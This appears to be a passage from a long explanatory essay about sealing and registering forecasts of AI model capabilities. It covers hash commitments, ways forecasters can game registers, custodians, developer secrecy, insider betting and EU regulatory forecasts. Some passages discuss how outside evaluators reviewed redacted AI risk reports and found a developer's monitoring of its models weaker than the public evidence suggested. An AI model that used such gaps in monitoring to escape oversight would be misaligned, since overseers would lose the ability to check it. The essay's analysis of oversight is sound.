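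The amount of work depends mainly on the hash function. The table applies Kelsey and Kohno's formulas to an imaginary machine that computes 10²¹ hashes a second. MD5 and SHA-1 are older functions with shorter hashes.

| What the cheat wants to fake | MD5 | SHA-1 | SHA-256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any text | 2 days | 10,000 years | 2 × 10²³ years |
| One of 1,001 possible scores | 2 seconds | 2 days | 1 trillion years |
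| The answer to one yes-or-no question | Under a second | 40 minutes | 20 billion years |

These figures assume brute force. Researchers have found faster ways to produce two texts with the same MD5 or SHA-1 hash, and Kelsey and Kohno note that a cheat could use them for the yes-or-no version. A forecast sealed with MD5 is therefore poor evidence, but one sealed with SHA-256 is safe unless someone finds a serious flaw in the function.

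A strict text format provides a second defence. In the general attack on SHA-256, the cheat has to add 92 blocks, or almost 6,000 characters, after the real results. Kelsey and Kohno suggest disguising them as a rambling story about how he made the prediction, with many small variations in wording. He can't do that if the record allows only fixed fields, such as a model, a test, a score and a probability. The nonce also needs a fixed length, because otherwise he could pass off the extra blocks as a very long random number.

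### Sealed answers in AI testing

Researchers have used sealing in AI tests, mostly to hide answers. In *First Proof*, published on 5 February 2026, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues posed ten mathematics questions that had come up in their own research. They had solved each one with a proof of about five pages or less, but had never put the answers on the internet. They posted the answers in encrypted form and released them on 13 February. Until then, anyone could try the questions on an AI system, which couldn't find the answers by searching.

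Encryption worked well for this purpose because the answers mainly had to stay hidden. But it does not always commit the author to one text. With the one-time pad, the simplest perfectly secure cipher, an author can later choose a key that turns the encrypted text into any message of the same length. This matters little for a mathematical proof, which experts can check no matter when it was written, but it would matter a great deal for a forecast. A forecaster who uses ordinary encryption should therefore also publish a hash of the unencrypted text.

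Abouzaid and colleagues also had to protect their questions before publication. They tried about 20 candidate questions on models from Google and OpenAI to see which were too easy. They turned off the setting that lets the companies train on conversations, but they acknowledge that Google still kept the data for three days and OpenAI for 30. A forecaster who asks a commercial model to help write a sealed prediction takes a similar risk, especially if the prediction is about that company's next model.

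The test also produced early evidence about a model that the public couldn't use. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reports that the company ran an internal model on all ten problems. Pachocki said six of the solutions had a high chance of being correct, and mathematicians soon pointed to possible holes in at least one of them. The first round had no official grading to settle such a claim. The organisers ran the second round as a formal benchmark, and *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) says they tested and graded four systems themselves.

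*Hashmarks* (2023) proposes using hashes for tests on dangerous subjects, such as biological weapons, where a published answer key could help an attacker. Experts write questions that have short, exact answers, and hash those answers. Other experts then answer the same questions, and an organiser keeps only the questions for which the hashes match. The organiser publishes the questions in plain text and the answers as hashes. A developer can hash its model's answers and count the matches, but somebody who doesn't know an answer can't simply look it up.

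These hashes hide less than Ann's commitment does. Ann can keep her nonce secret until she opens the forecast, but developers need everything that goes into a hashmark except the answer to check their models, so anyone can test guesses. Hashmarks slow this down with a hash function that takes about a minute per guess on one processor core. If the answer is one of 10,000 common chemicals, trying them all takes about a week on one core, but only ten minutes on 1,000 cores. A model that often comes close to the right answer can shorten the list. The method also marks a correct answer as wrong if the model spells it differently. In the paper's words, hashmarks "strike an imperfect balance" between letting people check knowledge and preventing them from acquiring it.

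People who discuss AI safety online have suggested sealing ideas as well as answers. Someone who thinks they know how to build a much more capable AI system may not want to publish the method but still want credit if a company later succeeds with it. A hash would let them prove they had the idea first. It wouldn't show they had good reasons for believing the idea would work, unless they had sealed those too.

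No developer or evaluator appears to have published a sealed forecast about an unreleased model. The closest example is the hashed plan for the physics test described earlier, but the models in that test had already been released. The tools are free and take minutes to use, so technical difficulty doesn't explain the absence.

Outsiders have only OpenAI's word that it registered its HumanEval predictions for GPT-4 before training finished. OpenAI could have published a timestamped SHA-256 hash of the prediction file combined with a secret nonce at the time, without revealing anything about GPT-4's scores to competitors. If it had then released the file and nonce with the technical report in March 2023, readers could have checked the date, the formula and the predictions for all six groups of problems.

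## Who keeps the record, and how failures stay visible

A timestamped hash would have let readers check that OpenAI hadn't changed its HumanEval predictions for GPT-4 after sealing them, but not whether the company had sealed other predictions and never disclosed them. Suppose Ben wants to exploit this gap to look like a brilliant forecaster of Northfield's next model. He picks ten yes-or-no questions about it, which have 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible patterns of answers, and seals each pattern separately with its own nonce and timestamp. When the results come out, one pattern must match all ten, so he reveals that one and deletes the rest.

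Everything Ben shows is genuine. The hash matches, the timestamp is months older than the results, and random guessing has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right. He doesn't need to seal every pattern. Sealing 100 different ones gives him about a 10 percent chance that one is perfect, and a well-chosen set of 128 guarantees one with at least nine correct answers.

*How to Crack Pre-registration* (Yamada, 2018) calls the scientific version of this trick "overissuing". A researcher registers many nearly identical experiments and reports only the successful ones, which reviewers can hardly detect unless they know everything the researcher has registered. Uri Simonsohn, a co-founder of the preregistration site AsPredicted, argues in *The file-drawer problem is unfixable, and that's OK* (2016) that hiding whole studies is a minor problem because it takes too much work. Only about one study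 in 20 succeeds by chance when there is no real effect, so a paper with four such successes would require 76 hidden failures. This is a good argument about experiments, which take participants and months of work, but it doesn't apply to sealed forecasts, because Ben's 1,023 failures took him almost no effort.

Sealing a prediction also doesn't oblige its author to ever reveal it. George, a pseudonymous user of the forum LessWrong, quotes a 2011 post there in which someone published the SHA-1 hash of a prediction. The quoted announcement doesn't include the subject of the prediction or a date for revealing it.

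### Making the other 1,023 visible

A public register can list each predictor's entries by name and number. Ben's perfect pattern would then appear as, for example, entry 618 of his 1,024, and readers would see that it was worthless. The register has to check identities, or Ben could open 1,024 accounts. A company could do the same by having 32 employees submit 32 patterns each. The register also has to allow only one prediction per entry, because Ben could otherwise submit all 1,024 patterns as a single hash, the root of a Merkle tree.

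Each entry should publicly list the questions it answers, even while the answers stay sealed. Otherwise Ben could claim that his other entries were about an unrelated subject. If the questions are visible, whoever keeps the register can refuse a second set of answers to the same questions from the same person, or accept it as a revision and score both.

A fixed opening date also helps, because if all 1,024 entries open automatically on 1 July 2027, everyone can see that Ben contradicted himself. But if he made each entry under a different invented name, readers would see what looked like 1,024 people with one forecast each, and Ben could claim to be the one whose forecast came true.

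Ben can also give a readable copy to a custodian, who can reveal it if Ben refuses to or loses his nonce. The custodian has to hash each copy on arrival, because otherwise Ben could hand over files that don't match his published hashes. A custodian who reads the copies would notice the contradictions immediately, but could also leak the predictions.

Finally, the scorekeeper can count every unopened entry as a failure, which gives Ben a reason to open them all. He states all ten answers in each pattern with certainty, so each right answer has a Brier score of 0 and each wrong one has a score of 1. If he opens only the perfect pattern and the rest count as entirely wrong, his average is 0.999. If he opens them all, his average is 0.5, because exactly half the patterns have the right answer to any given question. He would have got a better score, 0.25, by answering 50 percent every time. This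 rule requires the register, because the scorekeeper can't penalise entries they don't know about.

The rule may be harsh on honest people who never get round to opening a forecast, and *An Inception-Cohort Study Quantifying How Many Registered Studies Are Publicly Shared* suggests that there would be many of them. It sampled 169 studies registered by November 2017, of which only 104 had been shared publicly at least four years later. Researchers most often gave practical reasons for not sharing, such as lack of time or a new job, followed by null results and rejections by reviewers. But opening a forecast takes minutes, so lack of time is a weaker excuse for forecasters than for scientists, and a custodian's copy protects anyone who has lost a file.

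### What OSF and AsPredicted allow

Those 169 studies came from the Open Science Framework (OSF), a free service where researchers can register their plans. The nonprofit Center for Open Science runs it. According to OSF's *Registration and Preregistration FAQ’s*, nobody can edit or delete a registration once it is submitted. Researchers can make it public immediately or keep it private for up to four years, after which it becomes public. They can also withdraw it, but basic information about the entry remains.

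OSF hasn't always had this rule. *Lessons from the first two years of operating a study registry* criticized OSF because in 2014 researchers could look at their results before deciding whether to publish a registration, and could make a public one private again. In 2015 OSF announced that registrations would have to become public, at first within one year. Fitneva (2015), in *Re: Important Update to Registrations on OSF*, objected that a one-year limit would undermine her plans to have her students register their studies. She suggested four years because data collection for a doctorate usually takes that long.

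A four-year embargo is too long for forecasts of AI models. Ben could register all 1,024 patterns under embargo and publish only the fully correct one when Northfield's model comes out. People would think he was a good forecaster until the other 1,023 opened, and by then Northfield might have released another ten models. He could also withdraw the others, although that many withdrawn entries would look suspicious. A register for AI forecasts could prevent the delay by opening every entry about a model on the same day.

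OSF doesn't normally review what people register. *Submit Your Draft Registration* says that an entry takes effect once the entry's administrators approve it, or after 48 hours if they do nothing. Communities can run stricter registries on OSF, with moderators who approve submissions and withdrawals. But *Moderation Dashboard*, OSF's guide for these moderators, says that embargoed entries don't appear in the registry's list until their opening date. Readers therefore can't count the sealed entries before they open, which a forecasting register would have to allow.

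AsPredicted does not require researchers to make their entries public. According to its description of the service, an entry stays private until one of its authors publishes it, or "remains private forever". Ben could publish his perfect pattern there and keep the other 1,023 private. Simonsohn and his colleagues chose this deliberately. They built the site to stop researchers from changing their analysis within a study, and they accept that some studies will stay hidden. ZBW's *AsPredicted*, a guide for economists, notes that the site has no searchable directory of all its entries. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate what share of entries ever become public, a figure the cohort study calculated for OSF.

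Simonsohn also doubts that registers of all studies do much good. Readers have to search for related studies, decide which are comparable and combine results that may not have been posted. About 90 percent of studies on the medical register ClinicalTrials.gov had no results posted a year after they finished, according to a 2015 article he cites. Forecasts about a model avoid much of this trouble because the register can group them by question and the scorekeeper can take the results from an evaluator or a system card, so the predictor doesn't have to post them.

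A register should also keep a history of changes. The American Economic Association's register of randomised trials shows the old and new versions of each changed field and when it changed. The history of one entry (AEA RCT Registry, 2025) shows that the researchers added a clean copy of their analysis plan and apologised that the earlier file had contained tracked changes. The registry also lists MD5 and SHA-1 hashes of the plan, but a register of forecasts should use SHA-256.

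### A private server and a code repository

George built a small web service for sealed predictions. The user writes a public description, a hidden claim and an opening date. The server encrypts the claim and publishes its hash, then decrypts the claim on the opening date and publishes it with the nonce. Users can't delete claims, because George wanted to stop people from making many similar ones and removing those that turned out wrong. If Ben sealed his 1,024 patterns there under one account, the server would eventually publish all of them.

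However, users have to trust George. He acknowledges that he could decrypt claims early, though this would leave traces in the system's logs. He works in AI and doesn't give his full name, so a forecaster can't check whether he works for the company whose model she is predicting. The server also sends every claim to an OpenAI moderation service before sealing it. This may be harmless for most predictions, but it is a problem for secret forecasts about OpenAI's next model.

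If the service doesn't catch on, George plans to close it to new users but keep it running until the existing claims have opened. The plan is reasonable but depends on one person, who pays for the servers partly with donations. Forecasters can reduce the risk by keeping their own copies of the text and nonce and timestamping a separate hash elsewhere.

The forecasts in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* had no outside custodian, and the paper states that the registration was "not third-party". Gunner Howe, who wrote the paper, recorded them in a public code repository, where each saved change, called a commit, has an identifier computed from its content and history. The paper lists the commits that locked in each test and those that recorded the verdicts, so readers can compare what Howe predicted with what the paper reports.

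That disclosure matters because a repository's owner controls the record. Authors can give a commit any date, since the date comes from their computer's clock. The owner can also rewrite the history or delete the repository, although anyone with an earlier copy could reveal the change. Psychonomic Society's *Prediction, pre-specification and transparency* notes that repositories encourage many small commits and let people explore several paths in parallel "branches", while OSF is designed for a few detailed registrations. Ben could put his patterns on 1,024 branches of a private repository, delete all but one branch and then make the repository public.

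Howe could have removed most doubts about the dates by submitting each commit's identifier to OSF or a timestamp service the day it was made. But even a perfect custodian couldn't have ruled out running an experiment first and registering it afterwards, which Yamada calls "PARKing". Howe's models were small enough to train on a single graphics card, so a less honest researcher could have run the experiments privately before registering them. With a frontier model, only its developer can do this. A register can require predictors to declare what access they had, but the custodian would need the developer's records to check what they declared.

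### Choosing a custodian

No existing type of organisation is strong in every respect. The table compares what each could offer for sealed forecasts about unreleased models.

| Custodian | Independence | Security | Technical competence | Permanence | Power to compel opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | None for its own models | Strong motive to protect its secrets | High | As long as the company lasts | None over itself |
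| Third-party evaluator | Partial, because it needs access to future models | Experience with confidential results | High | Depends on funding | Whatever its contract allows |
| OSF | High | Passed an outside security assessment in 2023 | Good at keeping records, but doesn't check forecasts | Depends mostly on grants | Opens entries within four years unless their authors withdraw them |
| AsPredicted | High | Private entries depend on the site | Good at keeping records, but doesn't check forecasts | Copies public entries to a web archive | None |
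| Forecasting platform | Usually high | Designed mainly for public forecasts | High for wording and scoring | Depends on the business | Strong if it scores every forecast automatically |
| Government institute | Independent of developers, but exposed to politics | Can be very high | Varies | May outlast companies, but its mission can change | Strongest, if the law provides it |

A developer can keep a useful internal register, but outsiders have no reason to believe it is complete. An evaluator such as METR could hold the forecasts instead, since it understands them and could check the results itself. However, a veto like the one OpenAI had over METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would defeat the purpose of this arrangement. When the developer submits its forecasts, before anyone knows whether they will be embarrassing, it would have to give the evaluator an unconditional right to open them.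 If the evaluator also makes its own forecasts, somebody else should hold those.

OSF is the most practical home for the public list, but it has money problems. In *OSF is Changing*, the Center for Open Science announced that users could no longer create new projects from 16 November 2026 and that existing ones would become read-only after 19 February 2027. Preregistration continues unchanged. In *OSF changes: a note to users*, the Center explains that the old service would have cost $4–5 million a year to keep, and that regular income covered only 10 to 20 percent of this. OSF holds almost 300,000 registrations, so it has a strong reason to preserve them, but it would still be sensible to keep copies in independent archives.

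Some forecasting platforms already prevent Ben's trick for public forecasts. On Metaculus, each user has one current forecast per question, and the site scores it whether or not the user likes the result, so Ben would need 1,024 accounts. But FutureSearch's *Publish and Share a Forecast* explains that users can unpublish a forecast, for example if its question contains something confidential, and that visitors never see users' private forecasts. These options are reasonable for a research tool, but someone using it as a track record could hide their failed forecasts.

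A government institute could have powers that the others lack, such as fining a developer that refuses to open a forecast. The European AI Office already receives safety documents from developers and could hold sealed forecasts too. But a government that wants its country's AI companies to succeed may be reluctant to publish their failures, and public-records laws might force it to disclose forecasts early. Developers may also fear that officials will use a forecast against them, and so register only cautious predictions.

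Several organisations can share these jobs. A research registry could publish the numbered list of entries, with their hashes and opening dates, while other bodies hold the encrypted texts. The key can be split among three custodians, such as an evaluator, a university and a government institute, so that any two can open a text together but none can do it alone. If each custodian independently has a 10 percent chance of closing down before the opening date, the chance that nobody can open the text is 2.8 percent, compared with 10 percent for a single custodian. The same figures apply to the risk of an early opening if each independently has a 10 percent chance of leaking its share. The developer doesn't need a share of the key, so it can't block the opening.

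Some forecasts, such as a detailed prediction about a model's ability to help with biological weapons, should never become fully public. The custodians could open such a forecast privately on the due date and publish only its entry number, its score and the reason for withholding the text. It would still count in the developer's record.

The register could be small. *Study preregistration* (Wiseman and Watt, 2026) describes one run by the Koestler Parapsychology Unit, which has received almost 100 submissions since 2012. If five developers each registered 20 forecasts for each of four models a year, the register would receive 400 entries a year, few enough for one or two people to check identities, chase missing files and publish every result.

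## What predictors need to know and what developers keep secret

A register records predictions and their dates, but it doesn't provide the information people need to predict well. For example, McAleese's forecast of GPT-4's exam score was too low partly because he had to guess how much computing power OpenAI had used, and guessed too little. OpenAI's staff knew the real figure, but publishing it would have helped competitors.

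### What would help, and what it could cost

| Information | How it would improve a forecast | What disclosure could cost |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | It narrows the range of likely pretraining losses. | Rivals learn how much the developer is spending and may try to match it. |
| Training data | Better data can improve a model as much as a large increase in computing power. | Rivals can copy the sources, and attackers can try to plant harmful text in them. |
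| Training method | Later training stages can raise scores a lot while the loss stays the same, as with GPT-4o and o3. | A rival can quickly copy a method that took years to find. |
| Early snapshots | Their scores show whether the model is ahead of the trend. | Each extra person with access makes theft more likely, and an unfinished model may lack safeguards. |
| Internal test scores | They can be very close to the final results. | Weak scores put off customers and investors, while high scores on hacking tests show thieves which model to steal. |
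| Release plans | They largely settle questions about deadlines. | Customers postpone purchases, and rivals time their own launches to compete. |

Forecasters often don't need the most sensitive details. If OpenAI had published GPT-4's computing power, rounded to the nearest factor of three, McAleese's forecast would have been better, and competitors would have learned little more than they could probably estimate themselves. The exact mixture of training data would have been less useful to him, and disclosing it would have hurt OpenAI more.

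A developer's forecast can also reveal its plans. Suppose Northfield announces that its next model will reach a pretraining loss of 0.85, and a competitor knows that Northfield's models roughly follow the invented formula from earlier, *L* = 0.2*C*^−0.2 + 0.7. Solving for *C* gives 4.2, so Northfield must be planning to use about four times as much computing power as it would need for a loss of 0.90. If Northfield instead forecasts a range of 0.82 to 0.88, the competitor learns only that the factor is between 1.7 and 13. The wider range reveals less about Northfield's plans but gets a worse interval score.

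Northfield could seal its predicted number until release, but a good register would still show the question. If Northfield registers a forecast for a test of protein design, its rivals will guess that it is working on protein design.

### The case for disclosure

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, argues in a personal essay, *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), that companies' safety claims are too vague for anyone to verify, so outsiders first need much more concrete evidence. Publishing that evidence would let companies learn from each other's safety work, which is hard to do privately for legal and social reasons. It would also let independent scientists help set safety standards. These scientists would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else, but they gain much less from faster progress than company employees do.

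Her third reason is that other scientists can check an evaluator's reasoning only if it publishes its evidence and methods along with its verdict. Otherwise nobody can tell whether it investigated well, and a company can get away with hiring a friendly evaluator.

Cotra's argument about the risk of losing control of AI also applies to forecasts. A government that has to prepare for a dangerous model needs predictions from people who don't profit from it, and those people can't predict well without the developer's data. She accepts that some redaction is unavoidable. When METR investigated an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, it published an appendix on its methods but not its prompts or code. She thinks careful readers could still interpret the evidence about as well as she could.

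### The case for secrecy

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for not publishing everything relevant to safety. Some of the information could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive.

The best argument for secrecy is that disclosure can help competitors advance faster. Suppose Northfield finds a training method that doubles its rate of progress. If it publishes enough evidence for outsiders to forecast its next model accurately, its competitors, some of which may have weaker safeguards, will learn that the method works and roughly where to look for it. Anyone who worries that AI is advancing too fast should therefore want Northfield to keep quiet, even if they don't care about its revenue. Northfield also can't take the information back if publishing turns out to be a mistake.

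This argument is convincing for training methods and data. It is weaker for rough release dates and for safety results that the developer will publish within a few months, because these reveal much less about how to build the model. Outsiders also have trouble judging whether a developer making this argument is sincere, because a company that fears a dangerous race and a company that wants to protect its lead would redact much of the same information.

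### Sharing part of the information

Outsiders can make forecasts that depend on information they don't have yet. Ann could give Northfield's next model a 55 percent chance of reaching 75.0 on CodeTrial if the company uses less than three times the computing power of its last model, 75 percent if it uses three to ten times as much, and 90 percent if it uses more. After release, Northfield says only which range is correct, and the scorekeeper scores the forecast for that range and voids the other two. Unlike a single forecast, this also shows whether Ann misjudged the computing power or its effect.

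Northfield might refuse to name the range, so Ann also needs an overall probability to fall back on. If she assigns the three ranges probabilities of 30, 50 and 20 percent, her overall probability is 72 percent. Northfield could also name the wrong range, unless an outsider with access to its records confirms it.

A developer can also publish the information later, when it is worth less to competitors, as OpenAI did with its older models' losses. Old figures help people check past forecasts and fit better trends, but they don't reveal what is special about the next model. Waiting doesn't make every secret safe to publish, because instructions for making a virus may be just as dangerous in ten years.

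Developers could pool their forecasts anonymously by sending them to a trusted organisation or a regulator such as the European AI Office, which would publish only the average. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* suggests that such cooperation is possible, since Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in its assessment of the AI agents they use internally.

Averaging forecasts from only four companies doesn't give them good anonymity. Suppose the published average is a 35 percent chance of crossing some capability threshold within a year. A company that submitted 10 percent can calculate that the other three averaged about 43 percent, so at least one rival thinks it is much closer to the threshold. Publishing only a broad range would hide more. A pooled forecast also doesn't show which company is about to make a large advance, so it is little help in predicting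 any particular model.

Developers can also give a few outsiders access under confidentiality agreements. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. According to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), the team had six people, and Anthropic also gave them company hardware and a place to work.

Attackers can then try to steal the secrets from the evaluator instead. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from earlier that year. In March attackers stole a key for using public models and ran up a large bill, and in May others systematically probed METR's systems. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but it called both incidents near-misses and increased its spending on security. To reduce the risk, METR tells only the researchers directly involved about an unreleased model and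 has them use codenames. If a developer shares its plans with five organisations and each independently has a 2 percent chance of a leak in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is almost 10 percent.

### Anthropic's rules for redaction and review

People with confidential access can make better forecasts, but they can't fully explain them. Anthropic's safety policy addresses this situation. Since February 2026, it has required the company to publish a risk report every three to six months, and outside reviewers can read a private version and publish their conclusions.

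Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* lists four reasons for removing material from the public version: legal obligations, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy. The list isn't exhaustive. Intellectual property alone covers training methods, technical details of models and "other confidential business information", which could include almost everything in the table above.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), from April, didn't require the company to disclose each redaction. A later version does, and says Anthropic will aim to give a brief reason for each. But it also narrows staff access to the unredacted report. Anthropic had promised the report to all staff with regular clearance, and under the later version it promises it to at least 200 employees and a minimally redacted copy to the rest. Staff access matters because the policy relies on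 employees to object if the public version leaves out too much.

Outside review is mandatory only if Anthropic concludes that a model has crossed its threshold for automated AI research and the redactions are so extensive that a reader of the public version couldn't meaningfully judge whether the company's conclusions were right. The chief executive, the board, the officer responsible for the policy and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, can each decide that the redactions are that extensive. According to Anthropic, version 3.2, also from April, lets the Trust request a review in other cases and requires the Trust to approve the reviewers.

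Reviewers must not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with anyone there. They assess the report's reasoning and say whether the redactions were reasonable and whether any removed material matters to their disagreements with the company. They may not reveal confidential details such as a model's design, cost or size. Otherwise, the policy lets them publish whatever they like, including criticism of Anthropic's conduct.

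These rules give reviewers a lot of freedom, but they don't require a review when a company is getting close to the threshold, which is when a forecaster would most like to know what is in the private version.

### An unreleased model in a public report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows how much the public can learn about a model it can't use. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that the company had built two successors to Claude Mythos 5, Model 1 and Model 2. Staff were using Model 2 heavily to write software and generate training data. Anthropic described it as a noticeable improvement for many internal tasks, but a smaller advance than Mythos Preview.

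thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a detailed commentary, says that Anthropic intended Model 2 only for internal use. It was just 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5 on AECI, the capability index that Kaplan later used in his argument about loss. That is about a month of progress. But on a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8 percent and Mythos 5 scored 50.3. A forecaster who saw only the index would have expected a minor update, while one who saw the other test would have expected a model that could speed up Anthropic's work considerably.

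The report helped anyone predicting Anthropic's next public model by revealing that the company already had something stronger. But it described Anthropic's models as of 15 July, and the company published it a month later. METR's reviews of two of its sections appeared on 20 October and 5 November, after Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5.

### What the private version added

METR wrote the two reviews under different terms.

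| | October review, on misaligned models | November review, on automated research |
|---|---|---|
| What METR saw | The private risk report only | The private report and extensive other non-public data |
| What Anthropic could do | Block the review or remove any part of it | Remove non-public information |
| What readers learned about redactions | Anthropic removed nothing | METR described every redaction that was important to its conclusions |

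In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view in October. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of a catastrophe low, though mainly because its models' capabilities were limited. Reading examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

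Selective disclosure can mislead readers even when the developer doesn't intend it to. Suppose Northfield has ten incidents and its safeguards catch seven. It publishes those seven but withholds the other three, because describing them would show attackers how to get past the safeguards. Northfield has a good reason for each decision, but readers see seven successes and no failures. The evidence a developer withholds may therefore not resemble the evidence it publishes.

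METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found a similar gap in November. METR agreed that the risk had been low in July, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic said in its public report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and the company called a speed-up of more than two plausible. But it thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

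The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny. In an example from version 3.1 of the policy, normal progress is equivalent to a ninefold increase in computing power each year. Twice that rate would be equivalent to an 81-fold increase, and 1.97 times that rate to a 76-fold increase. "Below two" would have been accurate in both the public and private versions, but the two versions would have led to very different forecasts. Someone who had read the private version in August would probably have given a much higher chance that Anthropic would soon say it had reached its AI research threshold, as it did on 10 November.

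METR's better access also didn't mean that the public saw more evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a broader study published alongside the November review, says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". An evaluator with deeper access sees more confidential information, so the developer has more to remove. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, and it included a table of which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. But some of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers can't judge for themselves which one is best.

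Private evidence is sometimes reassuring. In 2025, confidential information from OpenAI made METR more confident in its upper limit for that company's models, and METR judged that Anthropic's redactions to a sabotage report were justified on balance. Two sections of a single risk report are also not enough to show how often public evidence is too reassuring. For each important redaction, reviewers could state whether the missing material would make a typical reader more or less worried. Forecasters would then know which way to adjust, and competitors would learn very little.

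### Trading on inside information

Employees and evaluators who know a developer's plans could also use that knowledge to bet. Questions about release dates make this easy, because one company decides the answer and many of its staff know it in advance. Suppose a share that pays $1 if Northfield releases its model this month costs 20 cents. An engineer who has seen that the launch is scheduled for this month can buy 5,000 shares for $1,000 and make a $4,000 profit.

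Prosecutors have already brought a similar case against an employee of an AI developer, although the alleged bets weren't about a model. ABC News' *'Survival is at stake'* (2026) reports that in May 2026 US authorities charged a Google employee with fraudulently making more than $1 million on Polymarket, allegedly by using inside information to bet on what people were searching for on Google. He had not entered a plea at the time of the report.

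The argument for allowing such trades is that they make prices more accurate. If the engineer and a few colleagues push the price from 20 to 60 cents, outsiders learn that a release is probably close. They may have no better source, because developers keep their plans secret. A hospital or bank worried about a model's hacking abilities could then install security updates sooner.

But that benefit is probably small. A price can't show whether buyers have inside information or are following a rumour, and an employee may trade only a few days before the release, too late for most precautions. The people who sold to the employee lose money. If they expect this to happen again, they will stop trading, and the price will then reflect less of what everyone else knows.

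The engineer has also broken a promise to keep the plans secret. Northfield would probably respond by telling fewer people about its next model, and would leave out the outside evaluators who could have made a well-informed forecast. The public could therefore lose much more information than the engineer's bet provided.

Trading can also give insiders a reason to change the result. If the market price implies an 80 percent chance of a release this month, $1,000 buys 5,000 shares that pay $1 each if it doesn't happen. An engineer who owns them makes $4,000 by delaying the launch into the next month, even by a minute. A tester could profit in the same way by changing the settings to alter a benchmark score, and someone with no control over the model could spread a false rumour and trade against the people who believe it.

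Kalshi told ABC News that preventing insider trading was its top priority. It opened more than 200 investigations in 2025 and exceeded that number in the first three months of 2026. It checks the names of traders in election markets against public lists of paid campaign staff, who aren't allowed to trade in those markets. It has also suspended three congressional candidates for betting on their own races. Like the engineer, candidates can influence the result as well as predict it.

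These checks will be harder to apply to AI models. No public list shows who knows a release date, and those people may include employees, evaluators, suppliers and customers with early access. Kalshi also searches social media and employment records, which might identify an employee but probably not the employee's flatmate. As of May 2026, it was unclear how far insider trading laws written for Wall Street applied to such bets. Members of Congress were threatening stricter rules, while the companies argued they could police themselves.

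Developers can ban employees and evaluators from betting on any question about their models without waiting for Congress, and can write the ban into every confidentiality agreement. If a company wants to know what its staff expect, it can ask them for forecasts and score the forecasts without paying out money. Whoever runs a public register could also require predictors to declare any bets they hold and any inside access they have.

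## Forecasts that regulators ask developers for

Developers may have to show regulators plans that they keep from the public. In the European Union, most developers of frontier models have agreed to give the European AI Office estimates of when they will have more dangerous models.

The rules on forecasts are in the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published in July 2025. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale risks such as those to public health and security. Following the Code is a voluntary way to show that they are doing so. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. A 22nd company, xAI, signed only the safety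 chapter. That chapter applies only to the few developers of the most advanced models, so many of the 22 companies probably don't have to make forecasts.

TechInformed reported that Meta had refused to sign, calling the Code too restrictive, and that no Chinese company was on the list. Companies that don't sign have to show in some other way that they comply with the Act. If a company does sign, the European Commission says it will focus its enforcement on whether the company follows the Code. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

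### What developers have to estimate

Each signatory to the Code writes a safety framework that divides risks into systemic risk tiers. The developer defines each tier by what a model can do, such as carrying out a certain kind of cyberattack, and describes the precautions that tier would require. Tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than the model has reached. The Code requires tiers for four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

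Under Measure 1.1(2)(c), the developer then estimates, for each risk with tiers, when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its existing models have reached. It can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it has to explain its assumptions and uncertainties. The estimate includes models that the public may never use.

In a report on a meeting of experts, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) recommended sorting a model into a tier before pretraining, when developers can only estimate its capabilities. It also recommended repeating this until after the model's release.

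METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) includes a blank form for the estimate. The developer fills in the probability that it will exceed its current highest tier within some number of months, and the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles for the time until it does. Northfield, for example, could give a 40 percent probability within 12 months and percentiles of 5, 15 and 40 months. Anyone who saw these numbers could score them later, but the Code would also allow Northfield to write "one to four years" without a probability.

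Signatories make a second, looser kind of forecast in the report they submit for each new model. They describe how they plan to develop the model over the next six months and how more advanced models may differ in capabilities and behaviour. They must update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

### What the AI Office sees

Measure 1.4 requires developers to give the AI Office unredacted access to their framework within five business days of approving it. The same applies to every update, which needs a version number, a date and an explanation of what changed. The AI Office can therefore keep dated copies of the forecasts, although the system wasn't designed as a forecast register.

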